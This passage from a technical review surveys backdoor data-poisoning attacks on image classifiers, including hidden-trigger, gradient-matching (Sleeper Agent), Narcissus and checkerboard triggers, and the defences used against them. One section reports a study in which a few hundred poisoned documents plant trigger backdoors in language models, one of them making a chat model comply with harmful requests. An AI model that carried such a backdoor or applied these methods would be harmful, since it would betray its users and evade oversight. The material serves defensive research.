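The top row is the control that Zhao and colleagues left out. The patch hardly affects a clean network, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy to 43.7% comes from the poison. With only two classes, every misclassified patched image is assigned to the target class, so the attack succeeded on 56.3% of them. That is far from reliable, and the success rate varied between pairs, with a reported spread of 15 points either way.

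Similarity between the two classes made little difference. Accuracy on patched images was 42.8% for hand-picked pairs such as school bus and bullet train, and 41.9% for pairs of dog breeds.

The attack was much stronger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on patched images fell to 18.2%, but the conditions were also easier for the attacker. Saha and colleagues added 800 poisoned images to 1,500 clean ones in the target class, and the patch covered about 6% of the picture and was always in the same corner.

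The size of the patch mattered most in the ImageNet tests. Accuracy on patched images was 63.0% with a patch 15 pixels wide, 43.7% with 30 pixels and 11.8% with 60 pixels. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a large patch can hide the object, so the backdoor may not account for all of the last drop. They don't report a clean network's accuracy with the 60-pixel patch, which would show how much of the drop comes from hiding the object.

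Raising epsilon from 8 to 32 had little effect, lowering accuracy on patched images from 46.0% to 42.2%. Since Shafahi and colleagues succeeded with a limit of 2, the pixel limit does not seem to be the main obstacle for the attacker. Adding more poisoned images strengthened the attack much more than raising epsilon did. The table compares the attack with BadNets, and lower figures mean a stronger attack.

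| Poisoned images added to 800 clean target images | Patched accuracy, hidden trigger | Patched accuracy, BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 21.4% | 22.3% |

The differences are small compared with the spread between pairs, so in this setting hiding the trigger barely weakens the attack. This matches the two-feature example. The last layer receives only features and labels, so a partridge with the features of a patched unicycle is almost equivalent to a patched unicycle labeled "partridge". Larger doses do reduce accuracy on clean images, which fell to 96.1% with 400 poisoned images, a third of the target class.

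### Results with more classes

A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of a successful attack when the network has many classes. In a two-class test, any mistake helps the attacker, because the only wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. A network guessing at random would give that answer half the time with two classes, 5% of the time with 20, and 0.1% of the time with 1,000. With many classes, a patch could ruin the network's accuracy without ever producing the attacker's answer, so Saha and colleagues switch to the attack success rate for their tests with more classes.

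Saha et al. combined the ten pairs into a 20-class problem with about 1,100 clean training images per class, and added 400 poisoned images to the target class. When they pasted the patch on images from the one source class used to make the poison, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time. In the fairest comparison, the two-class experiment with 400 poisoned images, accuracy was 21.4%, so the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time. The 18 extra classes therefore seem to have weakened the attack somewhat, though the number of clean images also differed.

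The attack's success rate was much lower, at 30.7%, when Saha and colleagues tried to make the patch work on images from every other class. They attribute this to the variety of the source images. Patched unicycles occupy one region of feature space, but patched images from 19 classes are spread over many regions, and a few hundred poisoned images can't cover them all. The visible triggers used by Turner and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues don't have this restriction. *Checkerboard* notes that researchers have mainly studied attacks of this kind with a single source class.

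The hardest test used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with one source class.

| Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 36.0% |
| 600 | 49.2% |
| 800 | 59.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.4% |

Even 1,000 poisoned images would be less than 0.1% of the whole dataset. But an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 photographs, so adding 1,000 poisoned images to the target class would make them over 40% of it. Someone inspecting that class would see many poisoned images but couldn't recognize them by eye. A statistical filter that Saha and colleagues tried also missed most of them.

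### Why the features have to stay fixed

All of these results depend on the victim keeping the earlier layers frozen. If training changes those layers, the features of a poisoned partridge image may no longer resemble those of a patched unicycle image.

Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen when they trained all the layers of a small pretrained network on data that included one poisoned frog, which matched an airplane in feature space. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog was back among the other frogs, while the airplane stayed among the airplanes. The decision boundary hardly moved. Training had removed the weakness that the attacker exploited, because that was the easiest way to fit the label. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) states the general rule that once the victim updates the feature extractor, the collision goes away and the attack fails.

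When Saha and colleagues retrained the last three layers of AlexNet from scratch instead of only the last one, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. The attack was weaker but still misled the network on about a third of the patched images.

This test favored the attacker, because Saha and colleagues computed the poison from the features of an earlier layer, conv5, which stayed frozen in both cases. In effect, the attacker had correctly guessed which layers the victim would leave alone. They didn't report what happens when the attacker matches features that the victim then retrains. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as ineffective against networks trained entirely from scratch.

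Retraining every layer does not hurt all backdoor attacks. It can even help an attacker who uses a visible trigger and wrong labels, according to a mathematical analysis by Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They compared a model with fixed features to one that can learn a new feature, and calculated how strong the trigger has to be for a given share of poisoned data, π:

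- with fixed features, the required strength is proportional to 1/√π
- with learned features, it is proportional to 1/π^¼

An attacker who cuts the amount of poison to a hundredth needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model can't learn its own features, but only about three times as strong if it can. A model that can learn features develops a detector for the trigger. In experiments on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks that learned their features also needed a weaker trigger at every amount of poison.

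In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned training images don't contain the patch, so the network can't learn to detect it from them. They contain faint changes that imitate the patch only under the network's old features. A network that is free to change those features can learn a visible trigger more easily, but it can also undo a feature collision.

Shafahi and colleagues partly solved this problem for their own attack. They made 50 poisoned images from different photographs and blended the test image into each at 30% opacity. About 60% of their attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog then succeeded, even with all layers training. The blending leaves real features of the bird in the poisoned images, so the network can't easily separate them from the test image. Saha and colleagues could not use this method, because blending in a patched unicycle would put a faint version of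 the trigger into the training data, which their attack is designed to avoid.

Another difficulty is that different networks compute different features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) says feature collision is reliable when the attacker knows the victim's model, and tries to relax that condition by making poison against several networks at once. A related method surrounds the image with poisoned examples in feature space instead of placing one on top of it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the classifier should then assign the whole region between the poisoned examples to the attacker's class, which makes the attack more reliable.

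The setting where the attack works is still realistic, because developers with little data often train only a new last layer on a well-known pretrained network. Starting from a private network or retraining all the layers removes most of what the attack relies on.

### The group's later work: training without labels

Saha and Pirsiavash next turned to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from unlabelled images and a developer later trains a small classifier on those features. There are no labels for an attacker to falsify or a reviewer to check, and the datasets can be too large for anyone to look through. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a patch 50 pixels wide on half of the images of one class, without hiding it. This affected about 650 images, or 0.5% of a 100-class dataset.

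They then trained a classifier on clean labelled images and counted how many of 4,950 patched test images from other classes it assigned to the target class. The results, averaged over ten target classes, depended heavily on the self-supervised training method.

| Training method | Patched images assigned to the target class | Share of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 830 | 16.8% |
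| MoCo v2 | 461 | 9.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 82 | 1.7% |
| RotNet | 63 | 1.3% |
| Jigsaw | 58 | 1.2% |

Clean networks trained with the first three methods made between 13 and 23 such errors. These methods take two random crops of an image and train the network to give them similar features. The patch looks much the same in both crops, so detecting it is an easy way to do the task. Because the patch appears only with the target class, the network comes to associate the two. RotNet and Jigsaw instead train the network to work out how an image has been rotated or how its pieces fit together, which gives it no incentive to detect the patch. In a further test that supports this explanation, putting the patch in only one of the two crops reduced MoCo v2's errors from 461 to 52.

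The same paper includes a defence that trains a new network to imitate the poisoned one using only trusted images. With twice as much poisoned data, the defence cut the errors from 1,683 to 38. But this required trusted data equal to a quarter of the original dataset, and accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With trusted data equal to only 5% of the dataset, accuracy fell to 32.1%.

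Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, removed the need for trusted data. Their method, PatchSearch, finds the part of each training image that most influences the network, pastes it on other images and counts how many of them the network then groups with the original image. A patch that changes the grouping of many images is probably a trigger. PatchSearch uses the most suspicious patches to train a detector, which removes poisoned images before the developer trains a new network. The detector caught about 98% of the poisoned images, though roughly half of the images it removed were clean. On one type of network, the attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for an unpoisoned network, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. PatchSearch would not find the trigger in a hidden-trigger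 attack, because the training images don't contain it.

### The group's later work: vision transformers

In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) tested the hidden-trigger attack on newer networks. They used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 600 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the dataset, and again trained only the last layer. Some of the networks were convolutional, like AlexNet, and others were vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to relate the squares to each other.

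They also tested a defence that operates while the network is in use. It maps which parts of the image most influenced the network's answer, blacks out the most influential region and runs the network again. The table gives attack success rates.

| Network | Type | BadNets | Hidden trigger | Hidden trigger with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 63.0% | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 56.2% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
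| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 52.4% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 69.6% | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 68.7% | 81.6% | 31.0% |
| PatchConv | Convolutional with attention | 46.2% | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| ResMLP | No attention or convolution | 27.0% | 23.2% | Not tested |

The hidden-trigger attack did worse than BadNets on every network except CaiT, by as much as 18 points on ResNet50. The original paper's finding that the two attacks perform almost equally therefore doesn't hold in general, even with frozen features.

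Subramanya and colleagues suspect that attention makes a network more vulnerable because it lets the few image squares that contain the trigger dominate the result. To test this, they replaced the attention layers in a small transformer with simpler ones and changed nothing else. The hidden trigger's success rate fell from 56.2% to 37.4%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%.

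Defenders can also use attention. In the transformers, the map usually highlighted the patch, even though the networks had never seen it in training, and blocking that region removed most of the attack's effect. In the convolutional networks, the map often highlighted other regions, so blocking them did little to stop the attack, and it lowered ResNet50's accuracy on clean images by about 10 points.

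This defence exploits the only time the attacker has to reveal the trigger, which is at test time. Li and colleagues point out that the patch is plainly visible then, unlike triggers that remain imperceptible throughout. Saha and colleagues accepted this deliberately, reasoning that an attacker can paste a small patch on an image far more easily than alter all of its pixels.

Blocking works best when the blocked region is the same size as the patch, but a defender wouldn't know the patch's size. Subramanya and colleagues tried regions from 10 to 70 pixels wide against the 30-pixel patch, and every size reduced the attack's success. Training the transformer with its most influential squares left out helped further. The success rate was then 42.0% without blocking and 8.0% with it.

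## Retests and successors when the whole network is trained

The original papers used different networks, datasets and amounts of poisoned data, so their results are hard to compare. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues published a benchmark that tested several attacks under the same conditions. The attacks by Turner and colleagues and by Saha and colleagues did badly, especially when the victim trained the whole network. Newer attacks do much better in that setting, either because they target the training process or because they use a trigger that networks learn easily.

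### The 2021 benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran most experiments 100 times. In each trial they drew one of ten trained copies of the network, picked the classes and images at random, made the poison, trained the victim and checked whether it misclassified one chosen image as the attacker wanted. The success rate is the share of trials in which it did. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/100), which is at most 5 percentage points, so small differences in success rate may be due to chance. Earlier tests were smaller. Saha and colleagues, for example, used ten random pairs of classes on CIFAR-10.

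The benchmark's terms can confuse readers of the original papers. In the benchmark, the "target" is the triggered test image, and the "base class" is the class that the attacker wants the network to output, so named because the attacker alters "base images" from it. Saha and colleagues call this class the target class.

Schwarzschild and colleagues began their benchmark by reconstructing the original experiments on CIFAR-10. They tested Turner and colleagues' attack with 500 poisoned images, a patch 3 pixels wide in one corner, an epsilon of 16 and a small network trained from scratch, and it succeeded in 86% of trials. They tested Saha and colleagues' attack with 800 poisoned images, a patch 8 pixels wide and a version of AlexNet with only the last layer trained, and it succeeded in 69% of trials. They then changed one condition at a time.

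| Change | Turner et al.'s attack | Saha et al.'s attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 80% | 18% |
| Victim normalises images and randomly crops and flips them | 1% | 11% |
| Epsilon of 8 | 10% | 59% |
| Frozen layers pretrained on other images (CIFAR-100) | 2% | 25% |
| Attacker makes the poison on a different type of network | 86% (already so in the original) | 2% |

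Random cropping and flipping did the most damage to Turner and colleagues' attack, but they had already reported this weakness and fixed it by putting the square in all four corners. The benchmark kept a single corner patch, so the 1% reflects that trigger more than the method. The drop at an epsilon of 8 probably also comes from the trigger. The benchmark applies the limit to the patch as well as to the rest of the image, so halving epsilon makes the trigger fainter, and Turner and colleagues had found that a faint trigger needs more poisoned images.

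A change of network weakened Saha and colleagues' attack most. Its 18% on ResNet-18 apparently comes from an attacker who knew that network's features. Poison made on AlexNet and used against ResNet-18 succeeded in only 2% of trials. Subramanya and colleagues later measured 41.8% on ImageNet with the same type of network, so the 18% is not a fixed property of ResNet-18. The 59% at an epsilon of 8 is doubtful, because the accompanying text says that nothing changed and that the original experiment already used 8, while the description of that experiment gives 16.

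The pattern of the patch mattered too. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced Turner and colleagues' nine-pixel black-and-white patch with Saha and colleagues' coloured patch, shrunk to the same size, the success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

### Standardised tests

The second half of the benchmark tests every attack with an epsilon of 8, a patch 5 pixels wide, and the cropping and flipping that most developers use. In the transfer tests, the victim freezes a pretrained network and trains only the last layer on new classes. For CIFAR-10, the victim has 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch tests, the attacker can poison 500 images of the full CIFAR-10 training set, or 250 images of TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs.

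| Test | Turner et al.'s attack | Saha et al.'s attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transfer, attacker has the victim's network | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer, attacker has a different network | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| TinyImageNet, transfer, attacker has the victim's network | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| TinyImageNet, transfer, attacker has a different network | 1.0% | 0.5% |
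| TinyImageNet, from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the attacks in the CIFAR-10 transfer tests, between 2% and 4%. Even with 250 poisoned images, which is every image of the target class, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded in only 10% of the CIFAR-10 transfer trials.

These rules are harsher than the original ones in several ways, so the table doesn't show which of them defeated the attacks, but it does show that the published success rates held only in a narrow range of conditions. The best from-scratch result on CIFAR-10 was 26%, for Witches' Brew. This attack has no trigger and makes the network misclassify one particular image. It works by matching gradients, as does the first hidden-trigger attack to succeed against networks trained from scratch.

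### Share of the data or number of examples

Most papers measure an attacker's effort by the percentage of the training data that is poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues reject this measure because attacks respond differently when the dataset grows at a fixed percentage. They poisoned 1% of the data in each test, from 5 images out of 500 to 500 out of 50,000. The last column of the table is for convex polytope, an attack without a trigger that surrounds one chosen test image with poisoned examples in feature space.

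| Poisoned images (always 1%) | Turner et al.'s attack | Saha et al.'s attack | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 26% | 100% |
| 50 | 10% | 50% | 88% |
| 200 | 4% | 56% | 76% |
| 300 | 30% | 59% | 55% |
| 400 | 68% | 62% | 43% |
| 500 | 92% | 53% | 26% |

At the same 1% poisoning rate, convex polytope would appear far stronger than Turner and colleagues' attack in a test on 20,000 images, but a test on 50,000 would show the opposite.

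The percentage is also a poor measure of how hard it is to place the poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same website. The most common website supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). An attacker who controls one popular website might therefore control a tenth of the images in a class, or 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equal classes.

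Language models provide the clearest evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models trained on more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the phrase.

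The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the largest model should have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In further experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell in the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a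 certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples each step includes.

This result does not apply directly to clean-label images. In the poisoned documents, as in BadNets images, only the trigger predicts the attacker's output, whereas in a correctly labelled photograph the ordinary features of the class also predict the label. The convex polytope results show that a hundredfold increase in the number of poisoned images can accompany a much weaker attack. The number of poisoned examples is still the better measure of an attacker's work, but how many an attack needs depends on the method and the dataset.

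### Matching gradients: Sleeper Agent (Souri et al.)

Sleeper Agent, by Souri and colleagues, was the first hidden-trigger attack to work on networks trained from scratch. Most of their experiments use an epsilon of 16, as Saha and colleagues' experiments did.

Ideally, the attacker would search directly for the image changes that leave the trained network with a backdoor, but this requires working out how every small change to a pixel affects the result of the entire training run, which is far too much computation for a deep network. Souri and colleagues instead look at individual training steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way.

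Two gradients matter here. The attacker's gradient comes from triggered images of the source class, with the loss calculated as if the target class were the right answer. A network that followed it would learn the backdoor, but the victim never trains on those images. The poison gradient comes from the poisoned images with their correct labels, and the victim does follow that one. The attacker therefore alters the poisoned images until the two gradients point the same way:

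mismatch = 1 − (poison gradient · attacker's gradient) / (‖poison gradient‖ × ‖attacker's gradient‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The mismatch is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a network has only two weights, the attacker's gradient is (3, 4) and the poison gradient is (4, 3). The cosine between the gradients is 24/25, so the mismatch is 0.04. A training step of size 0.01 on the poison changes the weights by (−0.04, −0.03), which changes the attacker's loss by about 3 × (−0.04) + 4 × (−0.03) = −0.24. The step moves the network towards the backdoor without using a triggered image. An ordinary image with the gradient (4, −3) would leave the attacker's loss unchanged.

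A feature collision works only while the early layers stay fixed. Sleeper Agent computes gradients over all the weights, so training on its poison pushes the early layers to respond to the trigger as well. The changes that would undo a feature collision therefore help the attacker.

The gradients still have to match throughout the victim's training, but the attacker can compute them only on a substitute network, called a surrogate. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while they make the poison, so that it resembles the victim's network more closely. They also choose to poison the images with the largest gradients, which affect training most. On CIFAR-10, the basic method had an attack success rate of 34.0%. Retraining alone raised this to 59.4%, choosing the images alone to 63.5%, and the two together to 85.3%. When they tracked the victim's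 training epoch by epoch, the gradients matched much more closely with both additions than with the basic method, which supports their explanation.

### How well Sleeper Agent works

The 85.3% success rate is for ResNet-18 with 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of the target class. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. With 100 poisoned images the attack succeeded 49.8% of the time, and with 50 images 24.7%. Halving epsilon from 16 to 8 cut the success rate with 500 images to 37.3%.

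Souri and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on poison made by the two older attacks, with the same class pairs, 1% dose and epsilon. Across three types of network, Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded 3.5% to 5.0% of the time, Turner and colleagues' 2.8% to 4.7%, and Sleeper Agent 76.0% to 86.6%. These results agree with the 2021 benchmark but are not fully independent of it, because Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein worked on both papers, and Souri and colleagues took their version of Turner and colleagues' attack from the benchmark's code.

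On the full ImageNet dataset, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Souri and colleagues give the number of poisoned images as 500, which is still more than a third of a typical ImageNet class. With half as many, the attack succeeded 27.3% of the time. Overall accuracy was about two percentage points lower than a clean network's on ResNet-18 and three points lower on MobileNetV2, which an owner might notice.

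An attacker who doesn't know the victim's type of network succeeds less often, but still far more often than in the 2021 benchmark. Poison made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded 29.1% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 32.0% against VGG11, an older convolutional network. Making the poison on several types of network at once, none of them the victim's, raised these rates to 42.4% and 55.3%.

Results range from almost complete success to very little, depending on the pair of classes. Like Saha and colleagues' attack, Sleeper Agent works on only one source class at a time. But the poison doesn't have to be in the target class. When Souri and colleagues picked the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes, the attack still succeeded 41.9% of the time at a 1% dose and 66.5% at 3%. A reviewer who suspects a particular target class therefore can't rely on searching only that class.

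### Triggers that networks learn easily

Other researchers have gone back to putting the trigger in the training images, looking for one that a network will learn from very few correctly labelled examples. These triggers are faint patterns spread over the whole image, so a reviewer may not notice them. They are still not hidden triggers in Saha and colleagues' sense, because the pattern is in the training data, and a defender who identified the poisoned images could in principle work out the trigger from them.

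*Narcissus* describes a trigger that makes images of the target class look even more typical of their class to a surrogate network:

minimise over δ: Σ L( f(x + δ), target ), summed over images x of the target class

Here δ is the trigger and L is the loss of the surrogate f. Zhao and colleagues minimised a similar loss over examples from all the other classes, so their attacker needed those examples. The attacker in *Narcissus* needs only images of the target class and, to train the surrogate, some public images suited to the same general task (other people's faces, if the victim is training a face recogniser). The attack is therefore practical for someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a dataset of many people.

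With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (0.5% of the target class), the trigger made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch assign 97.4% of images from all other classes to the target class. On a celebrity face dataset, the rate was 99.9% with three poisoned images. For 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, *Narcissus* reports rates of 4.9% for Saha and colleagues' attack, 6.0% for Sleeper Agent and 3.2% for Turner and colleagues' attack.

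The 97.4% depends on a trigger three times as strong at test time as in training, with pixel changes of up to 48 instead of 16. Lederer and colleagues retested the method with a limit of 16 in both training and testing. Even with 500 poisoned images, it succeeded 59.1% of the time on ResNet-18, but 85.0% of the time on MobileNetV2.

Lederer and colleagues' own attack combined an optimised trigger with gradient matching. Poison made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded 81.6% of the time against VGG11 and 90.9% against MobileNetV2, compared with about 30% for Sleeper Agent. To measure the trigger's contribution, they ran gradient matching with an arbitrary patch and with an optimised patch of the same size. Optimising the patch raised the success rate by 46 percentage points on average across three types of network. Some of that gain may come from the optimised patch causing misclassifications even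 in a clean network.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that existing faint triggers work much less well on images made by generative models, which developers with little data increasingly add to their training sets. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a clean network's higher confidence in a generated image's true class after the attacker has added the trigger. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this confidence averaged 0.33 for real photographs and 0.45 for generated images, which fits Turner and colleagues' explanation that a network does not rely on the trigger if it can classify the image without it. On a dataset of pet images, however, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, too close to explain much. The weakness may be temporary, because Xiang and colleagues also built an attack that adds the trigger inside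 the image generator, and they reported success rates 46 points higher on average.

### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

All these methods need a surrogate network and a long optimisation. *Checkerboard*, from May 2026, needs neither. Its trigger makes one pixel slightly brighter, the next slightly darker, and so on across the image:

change at row u, column v = α × (−1)^(u + v)

Here α is the strength of the trigger, 10 on the scale of 0 to 255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

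The derivation starts from the idea that a good trigger should stand out from the ways in which natural images differ from each other. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values. A pattern that contradicts this as strongly as possible is one that maximises

λ × Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β × Σ gᵢ²

where g is the pattern, with values between −1 and 1, λ and β are positive constants, and the first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. No pair can contribute more than (1 − (−1))² = 4 to that sum, and a pair reaches 4 only if one pixel is 1 and the other −1. Because the squares of a grid can be coloured like a chessboard, every pair can reach 4 at once, and only the checkerboard (or its reverse) achieves this.

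The proof shows only that the pattern is unlike natural images, so experiments are needed to show whether a network will learn it. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 0.4% of the target class, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch assigned 95.7% of triggered images from other classes to the target class. With a single poisoned image, the rate was 74.4%. In the same test, random noise reached 0.6%, vertical stripes 84.0% and a checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel blocks 33.9%. *Checkerboard* also tests the trigger on clean networks, a control that Zhao and colleagues left out. These networks assigned at most 5.2% of the triggered images to the target class, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poison.

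This qualifies Turner and colleagues' account of why plain stamping fails. A network can classify an airplane with a faint checkerboard as easily as one with their square, yet it learns the checkerboard from 20 images. Evidently, a network can learn a distinctive enough trigger even when the images are easy to classify.

On larger photographs from a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, the attack had an 83.8% success rate at an epsilon of 16 with 520 poisoned images. Those images were only 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, and with 460 the success rate fell to 59.2%. The attack also survived full retraining of three modern types of pretrained network, with success rates between 79% and 85%. It was weaker on small vision transformers trained from scratch, where it succeeded 35.8% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 53.6% with 100.

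*Checkerboard* reports success rates below 1% for Narcissus, Sleeper Agent and Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, but with 20 images and a limit of 10, conditions well below those for which their inventors designed them. A fairer comparison gives every attack 500 images and its own published settings:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Turner et al. | 23.1% |
| Narcissus | 50.1% |
| Sleeper Agent (Souri et al.), one source class only | 61.3% |
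| Faint stripes (Barni et al.) | 92.5% |
| Checkerboard | 100% |

Even these figures are hard to reconcile with the original papers. Narcissus had about half the success rate its original paper reported, despite using twenty times as much poison. Turner and colleagues' attack had success rates of 86%, 23%, about 4% and 1% in four tests, all of which used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a network trained from scratch. Differences in cropping, trigger strength and network explain at least part of that range, so a single success rate is of little use without those details.

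The checkerboard trigger is vulnerable to ordinary JPEG compression, which discards the finest detail in an image, and the trigger consists entirely of such detail. At quality settings of 85 or lower, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell below 1%. The coarser 2-by-2 version, with 100 poisoned images instead of 20, succeeded 47.5% of the time at quality 85, and 98.4% of the time when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength at test time.

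## Finding poisoned images and backdoored image models

A developer who suspects a backdoor can search for it in the training data or in the finished model. Two of the best-known methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, filter the training data by using the trained network's features to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. A third, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from only the finished model and some clean images. All three date from 2018 and 2019, and their inventors tested them mainly on mislabelled poison with visible triggers. Saha and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues then tried some of them on correctly labelled poison, with very different results.

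### Spectral signatures

A class that contains poison is a mixture of a large clean group and a small poisoned one. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The trigger is a strong clue to the label, so the network learns features that respond to it, and these features shift all the poisoned images in the same direction. The method finds that direction in five steps:

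1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the features of every training image and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred features vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images and train a new network on the rest.

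score = ( (features − class average) · v )²

The defender needs no trusted data, but has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain. The method removes 1.5 times that number of images from every class.

In an example with made-up numbers, a class contains eight clean and two poisoned images, and a network computes two features for each image. The first feature varies naturally among clean images, and the second responds to the trigger.

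| Images | Features | After subtracting the average (0, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Four clean | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Two poisoned | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

The squares of the centred values add up to 8 for the first feature and 40 for the second, so v points along the second feature. Removing the three images with the highest scores removes both poisoned images and one clean one.

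Suppose instead that the network responds only weakly to the trigger, and the poisoned images have the features (0, 1). The average is (0, 0.2), and the squares add up to 8 for the first feature but only 1.6 for the second, so v points along the first feature. Every clean image scores 1 and both poisoned images score 0, so the filter removes three clean images and keeps both poisoned images. The two groups still differ, but by less than the natural variation within the class.

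Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart:

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For the guarantee to apply, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 11σ apart if 5% is. Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, and the filter can still succeed when the condition isn't met.

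They tested the method on CIFAR-10, using mislabeled images with small triggers such as a single pixel or an X. The attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 main experiments, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst case, it left 57 of 250 in place. That attack had succeeded only 74.2% of the time, which fits the idea that a poorly learned trigger leaves a weaker signature. After retraining, the trigger worked at most about one percentage point more often than on a clean network. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the method needs the learned features.

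The filter discards a lot of clean data. With 250 poisoned images in one class, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. Accuracy on clean images barely changed in these tests, but it could drop more with a dataset that has few examples per class.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a different group from Chen and Dai, start from a similar idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A backdoored network classifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed limit because it detects a stop sign and a sticker. The activations in its last hidden layer should therefore differ between the two signs.

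The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, records those activations for every training example and sorts them by label. A standard technique compresses each example's activations to ten numbers, and k-means clustering then divides each class into two groups. K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

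- **Size.** Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, so a small cluster is suspicious.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. A score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggests poison.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If it mostly assigns them to some other class, they are probably poison from that class.

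On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean data with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews with a trigger phrase. Reclassification was the most reliable of the three tests. The size test was weaker because some clean classes split 70 to 30, about the same as a traffic-sign class with 30% of its examples poisoned. Zhao and colleagues also poison 30% of a class.

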